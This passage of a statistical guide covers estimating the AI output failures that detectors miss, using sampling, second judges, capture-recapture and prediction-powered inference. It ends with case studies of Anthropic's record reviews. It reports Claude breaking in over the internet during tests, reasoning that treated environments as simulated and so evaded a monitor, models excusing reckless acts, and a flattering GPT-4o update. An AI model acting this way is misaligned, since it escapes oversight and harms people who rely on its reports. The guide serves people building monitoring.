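Stratifying the remainder by screening score seems likely to help, because a failure that scored just below the cut-off is probably easier to find than one that scored near zero. Suppose 8 of the 10 missed failures are among the 100,000 conversations just below the cut-off. If the team spends half of its 1,500 reviews on those conversations, it would find 0.06 failures there on average, 40 times as many as it would find with a simple random sample of the remainder.

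That gain depends on the score still helping to separate failures from acceptable outputs below the cut-off. A detector for dangerous doses, for example, may score a flattering answer no higher than a harmless one. If the 10 missed failures are spread evenly over the remainder, the same plan finds 0.0015 failures on average, the same as plain random sampling. A team can check this by looking up the scores of missed failures it knows about from complaints. If most of them are just below the cut-off, strata are worth using.

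With a clean result, the upper limit for the whole remainder then rises to about 39,200. The limit depends on the stratum with the most outputs per review, so it is lowest when the reviews are divided in proportion to each stratum's outputs. Extra reviews near the cut-off are meant to find failures.

#### Letting a second judge read the sample

A stronger model can read a far larger sample than people can. OpenAI takes a random 5% of the traffic that its first screen clears and sends it to the next stage of monitoring.

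Suppose the assistant's team runs a second judge on a random 2% of the remainder, or 198,000 conversations. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of them, people have about 200 conversations to read. Suppose they find no real failures. If the judge flags 80% of real failures, the sample is as informative as 158,400 perfect reviews, and the upper limit is about 190 missed failures. That is about a hundredth of the limit from 1,500 human reviews, and people read less than a seventh as many conversations.

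The 80% may be too high, because the judge must recognise failures that the detector missed, and models tend to make the same mistakes. If the judge recognises only 10% of those failures, the limit is 1,500. If neither model can recognise a certain kind of failure, a sample of any size provides no evidence about it. People therefore still need to read some conversations that both models passed.

### Capture–recapture

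Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. If a tenth of the fish in a later catch have marks, the marked fish are probably about a tenth of the population.

Two detectors can take the place of the two catches. If reviewers confirm $a$ failures among detector A's flags and $b$ among detector B's, and $m$ of these failures are in both groups, the estimated total is

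$$\hat F = \frac{ab}{m}.$$

B caught a share $m/a$ of the failures that A caught. The formula holds only if B caught the same share of all failures, including the ones A missed.

Suppose each detector flags 1,000 of the assistant's conversations, so reviewers can read both queues in full. A has caught 60 of the 100 failures and B has caught 50. The estimate depends on how much their catches overlap:

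| Overlap between detectors | Caught by both | Caught by at least one | Estimated total | Estimated missed | Truly missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30 | 80 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Mostly the same failures | 45 | 65 | 67 | 2 | 35 |
| Mostly different failures | 15 | 95 | 200 | 105 | 5 |

When the detectors are independent, the estimate is right and precise, with a 95% range of roughly 85 to 115. No elusion test with 2,000 reviews is nearly as precise. But the range assumes independence, and it gets narrower as the overlap grows. When 45 failures are in both groups, the usual formula gives a range that ends at about 70, so the team would be confident that it had missed at most five failures when it had really missed 35.

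The estimate can be too low even if neither detector copies the other. Suppose there are 100 failures. Half are easy, and each detector catches 90% of them. The other half are hard, and each catches 10%. Within each half, the detectors' mistakes are independent. Each detector then catches 50 failures, and both catch the same 41, which gives an estimate of 61 failures in total. Reviewers have found 59, so the team would think two were left when there were 41. Failures that neither detector can recognise don't change the estimate.

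The formula can also overestimate the total, mostly when the detectors specialise in different harms. A detector for fraud and a detector for dangerous doses might catch almost none of the same failures, so the formula would give a total that is far too high. For AI outputs, though, overlap is probably the more common problem, because two model judges have usually been trained on similar text.

A model judge is better paired with user complaints than with another judge, because a complaint depends on what happened to the user. Complaints and the judge are still not fully independent, since a blatant error is easier for both the user and the judge to detect. A random sample is independent of any detector by design, but 2,000 random reviews of the assistant's log would find 0.02 failures on average, leaving almost nothing to compare.

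The method also needs a reasonable number of failures in both groups. If reviewers could read only a tenth of each queue and found six failures in one and five in the other, the overlap would usually be zero, and the formula would require dividing by zero. An overlap of one would give an estimate of 30, and an overlap of two would give 15. With numbers this small, the team should use the overlap only as a rough warning. If two supposedly good detectors have almost no failures in common, many failures are probably still in the log.

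### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023. A model labels every output, people label a random sample, and the differences between the two sets of labels in the sample correct the model's total. Let $f_i$ be the judge's label for output $i$ and $y_i$ the human label, with 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. For $N$ outputs and a sample of $n$, the estimated prevalence is

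$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all } i} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{sample}} (y_i-f_i).$$

The first term is the estimate from the judge alone. The second is the judge's average error, as measured by people. A poor judge makes the final estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the second term removes the judge's bias on average.

GLIDE's *Stratified data*, a guide to a statistics library, uses a simulated example in which an assistant serves three regions and 8.4% of its answers contain invented facts. A judge labels 4,400 conversations, and people label 400 of them. The judge is too lenient in every region, so the guide applies the correction within each region and adjusts how much weight the judge's labels get.

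| Method | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3.9% | 3.3% to 4.5% |
| Human labels alone | 7.0% | 4.5% to 9.5% |
| Both combined | 7.0% | 5.0% to 9.0% |

The judge's interval is the narrowest, but it doesn't contain the true rate. The combined estimate is as precise as one from 603 human labels, so the judge's labels added as much precision as about 200 extra human ones. In a one-sided test, the combined estimate was significantly above a 5% limit ($p = 0.026$), while the estimate from human labels alone fell just short of significance ($p = 0.058$).

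#### The correction when failures are rare

For the assistant, the same method can make the estimate worse. The judge with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags about 100,089 conversations. If people label a random sample of 2,000 conversations, it will include about 20 flagged ones, nearly always false alarms. Each false alarm lowers the estimate by 5,000, because each sampled conversation represents 5,000.

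With 20 false alarms in the sample, the estimate is 89 failures, which is close to the truth. With 19 it is 5,089, and with 21 it is −4,911. The standard deviation of the estimate is about 22,000, compared with 707 if the team used only the human labels.

The adjustable version in the GLIDE guide would avoid the damage by giving the judge's labels a weight near zero. The estimate would then be about as good as one from random sampling.

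Using the judge's flags to decide what people read works better. If the team uses ordinary stratified sampling, drawing 1,000 conversations from the flagged queue and 1,000 from the remainder and scaling up each sample separately, the standard deviation falls to about 330. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 10 failures that the judge missed, which no correction can measure unless people find some of them.

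An older correction has the same difficulty. Medical researchers have long used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If $q$ is the share of outputs flagged, $r$ the judge's recall and $f$ its false-positive rate, the prevalence is

$$p = \frac{q-f}{r-f}.$$

The assistant's judge flags 1.0009% of conversations. With the correct false-positive rate of 1%, the formula gives 100 failures. If the team had measured that rate as 0.99%, the formula would give about 1,200, and at 1.01% it would give about −1,000.

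*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) argues that correcting an LLM judge's estimates requires a set of human-labelled outputs. It also finds that a corrected estimate is more precise than one from human labels alone only under certain conditions, which depend partly on the rate being measured.

### How many human labels a judge can replace

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* has a formula for planning this. The team first decides how many human labels it would need without a judge, $n^*$. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's ratings and human ratings, and let $N$ be the number of outputs the judge rates. Solving the paper's equation for the number of human labels still needed gives

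$$n = \frac{N(1-\rho^2)}{N/n^*-\rho^2}.$$

With a target $n^*$ of 200 labels and a $\rho^2$ of 0.7, people must label 65 outputs if the judge rates 2,000, and about 93 if it rates only 400. Having the judge rate more outputs helps less and less, because the number of human labels $n$ can never fall below $n^*(1-\rho^2)$, which is 60 here.

A weak judge saves few human labels. With a target of 100 and a $\rho^2$ of 0.1, doubling the outputs it rates from 200 to 400 reduces the human labels needed from 95 to 92. With a $\rho^2$ of 0.8, the same doubling reduces them from 33 to 25.

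For rare failures, $\rho^2$ is approximately the judge's recall multiplied by its yield. The table applies the formula to the assistant, assuming the judge's recall is 90%. It shows how many random human reviews are needed with the judge to match the precision of 2,000 reviews without it.

| False-positive rate | Yield | $\rho^2$ | Human reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09% | 0.0008 | about 1,998 |
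| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.008 | about 1,984 |
| 0.019% | 4.5% | 0.04 | about 1,919 |
| 0.008% | 10% | 0.09 | about 1,820 |
| 0.00026% | 78% | 0.7 | 600 |

A judge that catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms in 1% of conversations saves only two of 2,000 human reviews. To save 1,400, it could raise only about 26 false alarms in 10 million conversations.

The paper also considers giving different groups of outputs different shares of human review. In one example, a judge rates 500 outputs in each of two groups, with a $\rho^2$ of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. To match a target of 200, the best division needs 94 human labels, a bad one needs 195, and an equal one needs about 101 by the same formula. The best division therefore saves about seven labels over an equal one. Across the paper's comparisons, the largest such saving is 12.9%.

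The formula needs a value for $\rho^2$ from a pilot study, and if that value is too high, the team will collect too few labels. A pilot can't supply this value for serious failures. If the human labels include no failures, they are all the same, so no correlation can be calculated.

Even a few human labels can also improve the judge. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) tested program-based judges that grade how relevant a passage is to a search topic. Sixteen human labels per topic raised agreement with human assessors by 0.10 to 0.17, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. More than half of the gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. Labelling the three passages that a search engine ranked highest barely changed agreement.

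The likely reason is that the written guidelines didn't make clear where one grade ended and the next began, and an example of each grade did. A team tuning a judge to detect serious failures would presumably also want examples from both sides of the cutoff for "serious". These examples have to be different from the labels used to measure the judge's errors, because a judge will seem more accurate on the examples it was tuned on than on new ones.

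### Two reviews at Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic searched two very large sets of past records for serious problems, using models to narrow down the records in both cases. The searches show how much depends on what happens to the records a model clears.

#### Contractor conversations about biology

Roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges on Anthropic's feedback platforms during the eleven months when blocking and logging were off. According to The Next Web, the company later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message these people had sent and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

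Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, in which contractors try to provoke harmful answers. That left 62 from neither source. Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could serve both harmful and legitimate purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse.

This design could find people who openly asked for dangerous information, if Sonnet 5 recognised the request. It was less suited to finding someone who spread a project over many innocent-looking questions. It also couldn't find dangerous answers to harmless questions, because the model screened only the human's messages.

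The random sample of 30 is evidence about the other flagged red-teaming transcripts, but even if none of the 30 was concerning, up to about 34 of the 378 could be. This matters because Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's requests would have looked like part of the work.

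The published account of the review mentions no sample of exchanges that Sonnet 5 did not flag. Human reviewers would have learned little from one, because even if they had found no harm in 2,000 exchanges, there could still have been about 200,000 harmful ones among 133 million. But a different model could have read a random sample of one million. Anthropic could also have used the red-teaming exercises to measure recall. If contractors had logged 500 attempts to get harmful biological information and Sonnet 5 had flagged 378, its recall on deliberate attempts would be about 76%.

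Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. The evidence for this is strongest in cases of blatant misuse by people outside the red-teaming programme.

#### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

Anthropic also ran the two-stage scan of about 481 million transcripts for break-ins by Claude. After the company's earlier search of 141,006 evaluation runs, a letter published by Rep. Casar's office in September 2026 asked whether Anthropic could affirm that the three reported incidents were the only ones. There was a fourth incident, in transcripts that the earlier search had left out.

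To avoid repeating that mistake, the wider search covered all transcripts from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, as well as many other evaluations, training environments and logs of subordinate agents (Anthropic, 2026). The search found the four known incidents and no others as severe.

The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging but weak evidence of high recall. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of catching all four. The earlier search found three incidents and the wider one found the same three plus one more, which gives a capture–recapture estimate of exactly four in total. But the two searches were far from independent. Both relied on AI and looked for internet access, and Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it ran the wider one.

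Claude's review of the 9.2 million transcripts that the first scan flagged could also have missed incidents. When Anthropic tested one of its regular monitors on the most serious of the four incidents, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The wider search caught this incident, so the reasoning evidently did not mislead Claude in that case. Reviewing a sample of the dismissed transcripts with the reasoning removed would test more directly whether such reasoning caused Claude to miss other incidents.

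Anthropic describes the two stages without mentioning any sampling of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first scan cleared. The omission matters less here than in the biology review, because a break-in over the internet nearly always leaves an address in the log. A modest random sample could still have revealed an ordinary technical fault, such as tool results missing from transcripts.

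Elsewhere in the same assessment, Anthropic did use sampling to estimate how often models in training excused reckless acts by saying the environment was simulated. It graded a sample of episodes from each family of tasks and weighted the results by the number of episodes in each family. This worked because the behaviour was fairly common, at 0.65% of episodes for one model early in training on certain computer tasks.

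#### Random samples in routine monitoring

Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Claude includes random samples. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary that quotes the company's report at length, one monitor checks everything that another has flagged, 0.2% of certain other traffic involving tools, and 0.02% of all traffic, though it doesn't always cover the last share. People then read about 50 agent records a week, chosen from the most concerning.

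A filter between the monitors and the human reviewers reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the company's tests it also removed most of the real problems. A random sample of outputs the monitors didn't flag can't reveal that loss, because the filter only removes outputs they did flag. A team with several screening stages needs to sample what each stage discards, including the last one before human review.

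### A mixed budget

A team that can do 2,000 reviews has to divide them between finding failures and checking for ones it has missed. The exact split is a matter of judgment. The table gives one reasonable division for the assistant, assuming a detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, which flags about 10,000 conversations.

| What reviewers read | Normal period | After a model update |
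|---|---|---|
| The detector's queue, ranked by preventable harm | 1,100 | 600 |
| Complaints, small clusters and conversations similar to known failures | 300 | 300 |
| A second judge's flags from a random 2% of the remainder | 200 | 200 |
| A random sample of the remainder | 250 | 750 |
| Second readings of reported failures and doubtful cases | 100 | 100 |
| Planted failures | 50 | 50 |

The detector's queue gets the largest share because it yields by far the most failures per review. Without ranking, 1,100 reviews there find about 10 failures. Spending all 2,000 on the queue would find about 18, so reviewing 900 conversations elsewhere means missing up to eight failures in the queue. A team that ranks the queue very well misses fewer, because the conversations it skips are the least likely to contain failures.

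Complaints and clusters can lead reviewers to failures that the detector doesn't recognise, and 300 reviews are enough to follow up several leads. If these reviews find nothing for months while reviews from another source keep finding failures, the team should move most of the 300 to that source. It should keep some for complaints and clusters, since a detector trained on past failures may not recognise the next kind.

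The second judge's 200 flags give the tightest upper limit on missed failures, about 190 if the judge recognises 80% of them. The plain random sample provides a rough check on that 80% assumption. With 250 reviews, people have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a type of failure that occurs in 1.2% of conversations, even if both models miss it, but they will almost certainly not see any of the 10 failures that the detector missed.

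The random sample becomes more useful as it grows. If the team reads 250 conversations a week for a year and finds no failures, the 13,000 reviews lower the limit to about 2,300 per 10 million conversations. Combining the weeks works only while the assistant and its users stay much the same.

An update breaks that condition, because the accumulated reviews and the tests of the detector's recall apply to the old model. The new model may also fail in ways that nobody has built a detector for, as the flattering version of GPT-4o did. The team therefore moves 500 reviews from the detector's queue to the random sample. This lowers the number of failures found in the queue from about 10 to about five, but it gives the team a 95% chance of seeing a type of failure with a prevalence of only 0.4%.

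OpenAI began to withdraw its GPT-4o update after three days, so most of a random sample spread evenly over a month would have come too late. The team should therefore read a large part of the 750 in the first few days, and check the detector's accuracy on some flagged and unflagged conversations from the new model. It can return to the normal division once the detector's yield is stable and the larger random sample has revealed nothing new.

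The team also has to record why each conversation was selected, because it can scale up results only from the randomly selected portions of the sample. It should add failures found through complaints to the count of known cases without scaling them up.

If the plain random sample does turn up a serious failure, reviewers should read similar conversations straight away. If the remainder held only 10 failures, a sample of 250 would include one about once in 4,000 attempts, so a common failure that both models miss is a far more likely explanation. The extra reviews should come from the detector's share and be left out of the estimate.
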